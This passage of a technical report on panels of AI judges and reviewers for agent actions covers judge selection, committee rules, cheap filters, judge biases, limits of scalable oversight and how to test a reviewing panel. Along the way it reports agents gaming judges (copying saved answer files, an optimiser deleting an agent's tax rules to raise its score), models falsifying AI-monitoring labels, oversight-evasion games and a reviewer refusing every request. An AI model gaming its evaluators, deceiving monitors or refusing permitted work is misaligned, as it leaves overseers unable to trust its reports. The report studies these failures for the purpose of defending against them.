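6. Repeat the search separately for each kind of case that the software can recognise in advance, such as deletions or uploads. A judge chosen here reviews only that kind.

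Suppose half the audit cases are harmful. The chance of harm is 80% when the first judge flags a case and 20% when it clears one, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A second judge that always gives the same verdict as the first leaves the risk unchanged, so its gain is zero.

Suppose the second judge agrees with the first on two thirds of cases. If the first judge flags a case, the chance of harm is 90% when the second also flags it and 60% when it doesn't. If the first judge clears a case, the chance of harm is 10% when the second also clears it and 40% when it doesn't. Adding the second judge lowers the risk by 0.02, to 0.14 (⅔ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.4). That gain is above 0.005, the threshold in the paper's main tests, so the second judge joins the panel.

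Zhu and colleagues define three roles for judges by these gains. A copy adds too little to be worth calling. A complement adds information across all cases, so the panel always calls it. A specialist adds enough on only one kind of case, so the panel calls it only for those cases. A judge's role depends on which judges are already on the panel, so a complement can become a copy when a similar judge is added.

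Zhu and colleagues tested whether their procedure could detect copies by adding four exact duplicates of one judge to a pool of seven. The procedure ignored the duplicates. A Dawid-Skene method, which weighted all the judges by estimated reliability, counted the same opinion repeatedly. That method's risk rose from 0.206 to 0.286 on LLMBar, a test of choosing the better of two answers.

### Few judges, one judge or all of them

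The candidate judges were mostly small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, plus the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each benchmark had seven candidates, except MATH-500, which had five. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

| Test | What the judges decide | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Average calls by selected judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
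| LLMBar | Which answer follows the instructions better | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| JailbreakBench | Whether a response is safe | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| Arena100K | Which answer people preferred | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| RewardBench | Which answer is better | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 | Whether a solution is correct | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

The selected judges did best on LLMBar, beating the full panel by 6.4 points with half the calls. Many of LLMBar's cases are built to fool judges in particular ways, so different judges were useful on different kinds of cases. With a stricter threshold of 0.02, the procedure always chose two judges, and accuracy rose to 74.4%.

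The full panel's poor result on LLMBar came partly from how its verdicts were combined. Seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 combinations, and Zhu and colleagues had only about 420 cases for estimating the right answers to all of them. When they used a fitted formula that doesn't treat every combination separately, the full panel had a risk of 0.180, slightly below the selected judges' 0.188. A companion paper, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), notes that a larger pool of judges uses up more of the labelled cases.

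One judge was enough on Arena100K and on SummEval, which asks judges to score summaries. On SummEval, consulting all seven judges in the simple way raised the risk from 0.045 to 0.060. On two sets of easier problems, a program could check the answers exactly, so the procedure chose the program and no models.

Calling every judge gave clearly lower risk than calling only the selected judges on RewardBench (0.020 compared with 0.029) and MATH-500 (0.054 compared with 0.068). The best method of combining all the judges had the lowest risk, or came within 0.0001 of it, in all ten of the paper's main comparisons. The argument for a small panel is therefore mostly about price. A designer who can afford every judge, and has enough labelled cases to combine them well, can usually call them all without increasing risk.

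The measured roles can also change with the data used to measure them. On LLMBar, the procedure chose DeepSeek and Prometheus as complements in all ten divisions of the data, but no specialist appeared in more than six. When Zhu and colleagues halved the audit set, accuracy hardly changed, but only about a quarter of the judge assignments in the two plans matched. They suggest keeping only the assignments that recur in at least half the divisions and collecting more labelled cases before relying on the others. An audit set of mostly ordinary cases was also a poor guide to a batch of mostly deceptive ones.

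The procedure needs a change before it can choose reviewers for agents. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, predicting a 0.1% chance of harm for every action gives a squared-error risk of about 0.001. Even a perfect judge could lower the risk by only that much, which is less than the 0.005 threshold, so the procedure would choose no judges. Squared error also ignores that a miss may cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm. The designer should therefore keep the step-by-step search but measure each gain in money, and estimate the miss rate from harmful cases and the false-alarm rate from harmless ones.

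### Committees that approve only when everyone agrees

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied how a committee's size affects safety and the amount of work it approves. Six open models each wrote a database query for each of 82 questions about an online shop, producing 492 queries. Committees of one to six of those models then judged every query and approved it only if all their members called it correct. To determine which queries were actually correct, Ullah and Serwadda ran each one on ten databases and compared its results with those of a query written by a person.

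Single judges varied widely. Some approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios approved nearly all the correct queries and less than about 60% of the wrong ones, slightly better than the best single judge. Committees of four or five approved few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, which a person would then have to check. The committee of six continued this trend.

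Most of this follows from the rule itself. The experiment also had few wrong queries to test on, because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly. Strictness is useful if a wrong query could corrupt a company's figures, but it leads to more rejected work and more calls.

A committee's performance depended on its members as well as its size. Committees with the two gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size, while those with weaker models tended to be near the bottom. The results also depended on which model had written the queries. The larger gpt-oss model was good at telling CodeLlama's correct queries from its wrong ones, but CodeLlama could hardly do so itself. A team whose agent always runs on the same model should therefore test the committee on that model's output.

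A panel that requires unanimity may also depend mostly on one judge. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes three judges that had to agree before a question could enter a test of knowledge about Taiwan. Two approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw, and the third approved 36%. The two lenient judges could have changed the outcome for at most 9% of questions, so the researchers gained little by paying for them. They replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects.

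Committees can save some calls by asking members one at a time and stopping once the result is settled. Under a unanimous rule, voting can stop at the first refusal, and under a majority rule, it can stop once the remaining votes can't change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) applies this to votes of 16 answers and saves 28% to 30% of calls without changing any outcome. But asking judges in sequence takes longer than asking them all at once. Stopping early also doesn't suit a panel with a committed judge, because the last critic may report the fact that decides the case.

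### A cheap filter before the panel

A larger saving comes from sending the full panel only the actions that look suspicious. A panel of five critics, two rounds and one judge takes 11 calls per action, so reviewing all 720 actions that went to review in OpenAI's snapshot would take 7,920 calls. If a cheap model screened those actions first and flagged 8.5% of them, the rate at which the first stage of auto mode's two-stage filter flagged ordinary tool calls, the panel would review only 61. The total would then be 720 cheap calls and 671 full ones.

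The filter adds its own cost. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a call to a cheap judge cost one eighth as much as a call to a strong one. At that ratio, filtering the 720 actions costs as much as 90 calls to the strong judge. The total is then equivalent to 761 such calls, less than a tenth of the original bill. Most actions also avoid the panel's delay because they wait only for the filter.

The panel never reviews actions that the filter wrongly clears. If the filter misses 6.6% of harmful actions, as auto mode's first stage did with overeager ones, and the panel misses 10% of the rest, the combined miss rate is 15.9% (6.6% + 93.4% × 10%). Adding reviewers can't bring the combined rate below 6.6%, so beyond a certain point the money is better spent on improving the filter.

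The cost test also works for deciding whether to use a filter at all. With a full call at $0.05, filtering saves about $0.50 per action, but it raises the miss rate by up to 5.9 percentage points (6.6% × 90%) by letting through harmful actions that the panel would have caught. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss costs $5,000, those extra misses cost about $0.30 per action, so the filter is worthwhile. If a miss costs more than about $8,400, the extra misses cost more than the filter saves. A sensible compromise is to send the most dangerous kinds of action, such as deleting a production database, straight to the panel and filter everything else.

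The filter should lean towards passing actions on for further review, as auto mode's does, because a cheap model is a poor judge of when it needs help. Lail and Markham tried sending a case to a larger model whenever a smaller one's repeated scores varied a lot. The variation was only slightly better than chance at identifying the smaller model's mistakes, and the best version of this scheme was less accurate on new cases than averaging the larger model's scores. *Who Drifted* adds a useful precaution by sending some cases to the strong judge at random, whatever the cheap one decides. If the panel reviewed seven of the 659 actions that the filter cleared, it would take 77 more calls, and over many days those reviews would reveal some of what the filter misses.

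## Where judging by models fails, however large the panel

Adding reviewers can't correct a mistake that every available model makes, and it helps little when the work is too hard for all of them or when an agent has learned what they will approve. Some of these failures have simple remedies, but for others the best available remedy is to take part of the decision away from the models.

### Judges that react to appearances

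A judge's verdict may depend on things unrelated to the quality of the work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the order of the answers and the wording of the judge's instructions among the known influences. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that some judges favour the first answer or the longer one.

Order is the easiest of these to deal with, because the designer controls it. The software can ask a judge to compare two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and count the preference only if the judge picks the same answer both times. In a panel, the software can show one order to half the judges and the other order to the rest, so that a shared preference for the first answer pushes half the votes each way. A committed judge may also give too much weight to the first critic's report, so the software should vary the order of the reports from case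 to case.

Every judge on a panel sees the same answer length, so if they all favour longer answers, their votes shift in the same direction and the majority repeats the error. A confident tone causes the same problem, and Laddha and colleagues suspected that it led debaters to abandon correct verdicts. A mixed panel helps only if some of its members don't share the preference.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* corrects for the judge's mistakes by including its error rates in the calculation. Like Jain and colleagues' correction for leniency, this improves the overall estimate but not the individual verdicts.

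Tidy work can also hide serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One program would eventually crash because it kept requesting memory in a busy loop and never released it. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. It had identified the code that discarded errors but misclassified it as a safety feature, so an instruction to look more carefully would not have helped.

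Wahi's judges all came from one family of models, so these cases don't show how a mixed panel would do. The experiment by Jain and colleagues gives little reason to expect a mixed panel to do better, since a majority vote of 14 models caught only 19% of the invalid feedback.

Rewriting the judge's instructions did not fix its leniency either. Wahi tried tighter definitions, caps on the score for known defects, and step-by-step checks. After four rounds, the share of ratings that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised the share to 51.9%. That increase is only five of 54 code projects, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54, so the true gain is uncertain.

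### Labels and authorship

A label can change a verdict even when the work stays the same. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and replaced only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the average rating fell compared with versions stating that the authors had used no AI. In these runs, the reviewers gave a rating without writing a review first.

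| Reviewer | An AI agent ran the research and the authors checked each step | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.14 | 4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.48 | 0.52 |

In the middle column, only the falls for Jev, Sonnet and Argon are too large to attribute to chance. The average across the six reviewers is 0.19 points, so a mixed panel would dilute Argon's bias. But every reviewer marked a paper down when AI had done all the work, so no combination of these six would remove that penalty. Taking the median instead of the average would limit the influence of Flash and Jev, and reduce the penalty from 1.4 points to about 0.5.

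Even a small penalty can change a decision. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers. Where the penalty for using an agent was significant, a statement that an agent was used led the reviewer to reject 8% to 18% of the accepted papers, beyond those a second review would have rejected anyway.

Reviewers may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran, but Leysen and colleagues argue that this doubt should lead them to examine the data and code, and that these reviewers lowered the rating without checking anything. They suggest that conferences consider hiding the statement about AI use from AI reviewers. A panel's software can also hide which model proposed an action, unless a critic needs to know.

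Writing a review first reduced most of the penalties, and Flash's penalty fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. This fits Wahi's result on giving reasons before scores. However, writing reviews first may weaken a panel, because Kohli found that judges' errors became more alike when they reasoned step by step.

Hiding names helps less when a judge favours its own work, because the judge may favour text that reads like its own. A mixed panel dilutes this preference, since only some of its members are related to the agent. However, Leysen and colleagues cite research in which language models preferred descriptions written by language models to human descriptions of the same items, and a panel of only models may share that preference. The practical effect is uncertain. At real conferences, AI-assisted reviews at first seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared once researchers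 accounted for the papers' quality.

### Work the judge could not do itself

A judge that can't answer a question correctly has trouble marking other answers to it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much human marking such a judge can save.

Suppose a designer wants to know how often an agent is right. People could mark 1,000 of its answers. Alternatively, a model could mark a very large number of answers cheaply while people mark a smaller random sample, which the designer uses to correct the model's bias:

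estimate = judge's average mark + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

This estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on r, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. With the best weighting of the judge's marks, people need to mark 1 − r² times as many answers for the same precision as they would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method of this kind can do better. They also prove that r² is at most one half if the judge marks correctly no more often than the agent answers correctly. In that case, the judge saves at most half the human marks, however many answers it marks.

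Suppose the agent answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks 90% of answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, the agent gets 100 wrong and the judge mismarks 100. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 right ones, so half its rejections are mistakes. Even then, people would have to mark 556 answers to match the precision of 1,000 human marks. If the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, people would have to mark 610. A judge that approves everything also marks 90% of answers correctly, but people would still have to mark all 1,000.

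In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit may also not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when the judge can run a test.

The proof covers any cheap source of verdicts, so it applies to a panel as well as to a single judge. A panel escapes the limit only if its combined verdict is right more often than the agent is, which is hard because most of what agents do is harmless. The panel described at the start has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10 in every 1,000 actions are harmful. For every 1,000 actions, the panel misjudges about 52, while the agent gets 10 wrong. By the formula above, this panel would save only about 10% of the human marks needed to measure how often the agent does harm. The limit applies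 to measuring an agent's error rate, not to stopping its errors, and this panel would still block eight of the ten harmful actions.

A weak judge can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. One agent gets the same 70 right plus ten more, and a better agent gets those 80 right plus another ten. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives the first agent 90% and the better agent 80%, when their true scores are 80% and 90%. A panel makes the same mistake if most of its judges give the same wrong answers.

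Real rankings are also distorted, though less severely. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, yet the order of ten leading models changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues graded them against its answers instead of the correct ones.

### As the gap in ability grows

An agent that is trying to get something past its overseer makes the overseer's weakness more serious. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied four games in which one model tries to defeat another model's oversight. They measured ability in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability:

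| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two debaters argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses would win half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Success falls further as the gap grows. The estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so each extra one adds a chance of failure.

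Mafia is the most like a panel of these games, because five players on the overseer's side discuss their suspicions and vote. Having five players doesn't make up for the gap in ability, although they also lack information that a panel reviewing an agent might have.

These percentages come from trend lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results of many games. The games are simple, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the opponents were instructed to deceive and had not learned to do so. The figures are therefore weak evidence of a real panel's miss rate. The direction of the trends is more informative than the exact numbers, and it varied between games. In Wargames, stronger overseers won more often but stronger opponents did not, so a better overseer would help more there than the size of the gap suggests.

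### When nobody can check the answer

Some judgements have no test or answer key, and even experts disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, was better. Groups of four experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

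The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. The models' scores have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so nearly all of them are consistent with guessing, which would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

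If nine judges were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 73% of the time. Real judges share errors, and adding ones that are close to guessing would dilute the best model's vote. Models may also share a weakness in comparing proposals that answer the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question when judging such pairs, and a panel of models that all did this would tend to make the same mistakes.

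The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss the proposals before settling on the scores that became the answer key. Discussing the proposals and focusing on confident scores raised the researchers' agreement from 53% to 68%, before pairs with similar scores were dropped from the test. Agreement among researchers also doesn't prove that the proposal they prefer would lead to better research.

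### Agents that learn what the judge approves

A judge's mistakes do more damage when someone uses its reviews to select an agent. Suppose 100 versions of an agent are equally good, and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 12.5 points better than average from error alone.

A panel reduces this false gain but doesn't eliminate it. If nine judges err independently and the designer averages their scores, the best-scoring version appears 4.2 points better. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the false gain is 8.5 points, and even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 7.8. Training demands more of the judges than this example does, because it selects repeatedly and can move the agent towards whatever they overrate.

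Researchers met this problem earlier with reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. In 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that a language model exploited reward models' errors less when it was trained against several of them together. This worked better when the reward models had separate initial training than when they differed only in their final training. Even then, all the reward models shared some errors, which the language model could still exploit.

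In 2026, Wahi found similar problems without training any model, in systems where one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept changes that did not lower the score. On a contract-review task, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords. The optimising model added a fixed preamble full of them, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

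Sometimes the fault lay outside the judge. In one test, agents found the expected answers in saved files and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. A larger panel would also have passed the copied answers, since they matched the answer key. In another case, a software error had recorded a contract with missing tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked this as a mistake, and the model optimising the agent deleted the agent's tax rules to raise the agent's score.

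Retries create the same pressure on a smaller scale. Wahi let the optimising model revise a rejected change up to three times with the earlier objections in memory. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only suit that judge better. An agent that receives a panel's reasons for refusal also learns about the panel. A designer can withhold one reviewer's reports from the agent and check whether that reviewer also rates the revision more favourably.

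Informal reports describe the same tendency in current models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at aiming for what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants.

Reviewers may also fail to report honestly on other models. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include examples of frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring, so a panel should not rely entirely on its reviewers being honest.

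### Letting fixed rules decide what they can

Wahi responds to these failures by keeping the model judge as an adviser and giving the final say to checks that no argument can influence. The judge's approval can't override a fixed rule that rejects a change, but the judge can still object when the rule finds nothing wrong. The system also reruns the agent after each change and undoes the change if the score falls.

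These checks stopped or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of changes. In six of those cases, the judge had approved a change that then lowered the agent's score, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge could not predict how the agent would behave from reading its new instructions. The tests were mostly small, and Wahi did not compare the system with one that lacked the checks, so their total benefit is unknown.

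*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by turning a user's request into logical rules. In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival if the agent books a flight. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March.

FORMALJUDGE first splits the request into small factual questions, such as the total cost and the arrival date. It reads the answers from the booking records where it can and uses a model for the rest. A model then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for writing programs with mathematical proofs, and the logic solver Z3 checks them. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day before the flight arrives, so the booking fails. A model reading the whole record at once might overlook that difference.

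Zhou and colleagues tested this on the records of seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in every method. The table shows accuracy averaged over the agents:

| Test | Model judge alone | Model judge that writes Python checks | FORMALJUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (users' requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

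The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6% over model judges, though its detailed results show a gain of 17.7 percentage points over the model judge alone.

FORMALJUDGE also remained more accurate than ordinary judges as agents grew stronger. When models from the Qwen-2.5 family judged one another, ordinary judges detected deception with 78% to 85% accuracy in the smallest agents but 62% to 71% in the largest. FORMALJUDGE stayed between 91% and 96%, and the smallest model could use it to judge the largest with more than 90% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the ordinary judges' decline to the larger agents' more convincing fake files and explanations. FORMALJUDGE ignores an agent's explanations and checks facts drawn from its actions and their results.

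The reference verdicts for the main comparison came from three leading models, not from people. Each model reviewed every record three times, and the majority decided. The method may therefore share those models' errors. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, yet when it judged alone, its agreement with the reference was only about 60%, which is surprisingly low. The reference models saw the agents' full records, which may explain some of the gap, but the single judge may also have been a weak comparison.

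It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from formal proof. Zhou and colleagues argue that proofs cover all possible inputs, while a Python check can contain errors or miss unusual cases. But in the Paris example, the costs and dates are already fixed, so a few lines of correct Python would give the same answer. Splitting the request into small questions may matter more than the language the rules are written in.

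### Requests that no rule can capture

The main objection to formal checks is that someone first has to turn the request into a rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure can do this for every request, and trace most of their remaining errors to the models that interpret requests and extract facts.

The Paris example contains such a gap. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only requires it to start on that day or later. A hotel booking from 18 March would pass with a correct proof, even though it would leave the traveller with nowhere to sleep for two nights. Several models translating the request separately might expose the difference, but they might all make the same mistake.

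In some fields, a program can compare decisions directly with accepted answers. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) used a fixed program to score nine models' decisions about cancer treatment. The program always gives the same answers the same verdict, and no model marks its own work. This method requires people to write down in advance what counts as a correct answer.

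Fixed rules can also be wrong. One of Wahi's rules accepted a quotation from a contract only if it shared enough words with the reference quotation. It failed agents that quoted just the sentence that mattered, although people considered their answers correct. Another rule searched for known phrasings that tell an agent to read files, so a new phrasing could get past it. Wahi also found no fixed check that would correctly rank faults like those in one contract, where a judge treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year term.

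In the branch-deletion case, a fixed rule could block any deletion from the server unless the user has named the branches. That rule would stop the command, but it would also stop the agent when a user had clearly asked it to delete every merged branch from the server. It also wouldn't settle whether "clean up old branches" includes the server. A model can help interpret the phrase, but only the user can confirm what they meant. Most of auto mode's misses were problems of this kind, in which it misread what the user had consented to.

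Wahi proposes a panel that combines rules with argument. An examiner lists the facts without giving a score, an advocate argues for the work, and a challenger looks for serious faults. An adjudicator then checks the challenger's claims against the facts. If the adjudicator confirms a critical fault, a fixed rule caps the score regardless of the advocate's case. This would prevent a judge from noticing a fault and then excusing it, as happened with the program that discarded errors. Wahi has not tested the design, and a fault the challenger misses would not trigger the cap.

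## Testing a panel before and during use

A panel that misses half of all harmful actions may write reports as convincing as those of a panel that misses none, so its designer has to measure it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect harmful actions that agents have really proposed, plant others, and add many ordinary harmless ones.
2. Have people decide the correct verdict on each case without seeing the panel's.
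3. Hold some cases back while choosing models, instructions and thresholds.
4. Run each member and the whole panel on the held-back cases. Calculate the miss rate from the harmful cases and the false-alarm rate from the harmless ones.
5. Give the same cases to the best single judge and to human reviewers.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the agent, a critic, the judge or their instructions.

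### Collecting cases

Harmful actions that an agent has actually taken are the most realistic test cases, but there may be too few of them. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents repeat 128 tasks after telling them whose jobs, files, services or branches they could change. None of the agents overstepped in any of the 384 runs, so there were no unauthorised actions on which to measure the reviewers' misses. A designer whose agent behaves this well has to plant unauthorised actions to test the panel.

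Planted cases are most informative in pairs whose correct verdicts are opposite. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests each scenario in four authorisation contexts, and *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) keeps the starting material identical and changes only the records behind it. For the branch deletion, a designer could test the same command once with the request "clean up old branches" and once with "delete these twelve branches from the server". A reviewer that refuses every deletion would judge half of these cases correctly but would not get both cases right in any pair.

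If a designer picks cases because earlier models failed on them, the miss rate will look higher than it is in ordinary use. *DEPUTYBENCH* therefore separates a challenge set, chosen partly by looking at models' results, from a suite registered in advance.

### Fixing the correct verdicts

One person's verdict may be a poor answer key when the work is debatable. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, examined 36,464 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference, each with three human reviews. One reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. People probably agree more often about whether a command exceeds a written permission, but at least two should still judge each case separately and then discuss their differences.

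Even carefully assigned labels need correcting. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes this problem in testing AI fact checkers and recommends auditing the answer key before scoring anything against it. If people recheck only the cases where the panel disagrees with the key, every correction raises the panel's score, so they should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

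*Soei* (2026) found such mistakes by auditing a set of rules that decides whether a coding agent checked its own work. Its first author read 30 random cases for each version of the rules. In the first audit, the author had dismissed some short commands because they did not look like tests, although agents often used them to check their work. A later version of the rules counted copying a script to another machine as running it. These errors were visible only in the raw sequence of commands, not in the overall rates.

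### Holding cases back

A designer who uses some cases to adjust a panel needs different cases to test whether it works, just as when setting a threshold. *Same Operation, Different Permission* keeps 40 inputs for development and 160 for the test, and does not combine their scores. The designer should also use the development cases to choose the best single judge to compare with the panel, because choosing it by its test score would favour it over the panel.

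Another risk of public cases is that the models may have seen the answers in training. Among papers whose conference decisions were already public, Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 and accepted all of them, when Guo would have expected it to accept about five. Testing a panel therefore requires some unpublished cases.

### How little a small sample proves

Auto mode's published miss rate of 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases are a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. If the same rate were measured on 200 cases, the interval would be 12% to 23%, and on 1,000 cases it would be 15% to 19%.

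A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence that a panel rarely misses harmful cases. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n harmful cases is (1 − p) to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a panel that catches all 20 harmful cases in a test could still miss up to about 15% of harmful cases in use. To lower that limit to 1%, the panel would have to catch all the harmful cases in a test of 300.

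These calculations treat every case as independent. The 160 test inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* come from only 40 scenarios, so a reviewer that misunderstands one scenario may get several inputs wrong. The uncertainty is then larger than it would be with 160 independent cases.

Models also give different answers to the same case on different runs. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single run could have given a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

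Comparing a panel with a single judge takes fewer cases if both review the same ones, because only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the panel catches eight harmful actions that the judge misses, and the judge catches two that the panel misses. Two equally good reviewers would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the panel is better. A split of nine to one or more uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

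### Why auto mode scored both 17% and 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, in which 81% of unauthorised actions went through. The test gave an agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named a single target, and others covered a range of items, only some of which the user had authority over.

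A fixed rule listed the authorised targets for each request by ticket number, owner and environment. Claude Opus then read the record of each session and decided whether each action affected only targets on the list. A person checked 50 of the 253 labels and agreed with 44. By the same calculation as before, the person might have disputed between 6% and 24% of the labels if they had checked all 253.

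| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 160 actions the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| 93 file edits it never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits explain part of the gap. The simulated systems kept their records inside the project folder, where auto mode does not review edits. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list of files directly. Real systems often keep such records where an agent can't edit them, so the share of edits may be lower in practice. But a test of the reviewing model alone would have missed these edits.

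On the actions the reviewer did see, the miss rate was still 70%, and the choice of cases matters most here. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 17% comes from a curated set of 52 overeager actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Somebody had objected to each of those actions, which probably made many of them easier to recognise as wrong. The independent test placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Ji and colleagues themselves say the two figures are not directly comparable.

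Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to later versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions their own agents proposed. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but did not say whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, so it counted as a miss when the reviewer approved deleting a colleague's file.

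They then added the missing rule to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rule added | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates therefore mostly measure what reviewers do when nobody has told them the limits. The misses still do harm because the colleague loses the file, and a cautious reviewer would have asked whose files the user meant. With the original requests, the reviewers blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at statistically indistinguishable rates. A miss rate is hard to interpret unless its publisher says how people or rules defined a harmful action, what the request stated and what the reviewer could see.

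In this study, Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewing model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocked those actions by default, so misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but false alarms on another 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. A test should count missing verdicts separately, even if the product treats them as decisions to block.

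### Planted errors and clean copies

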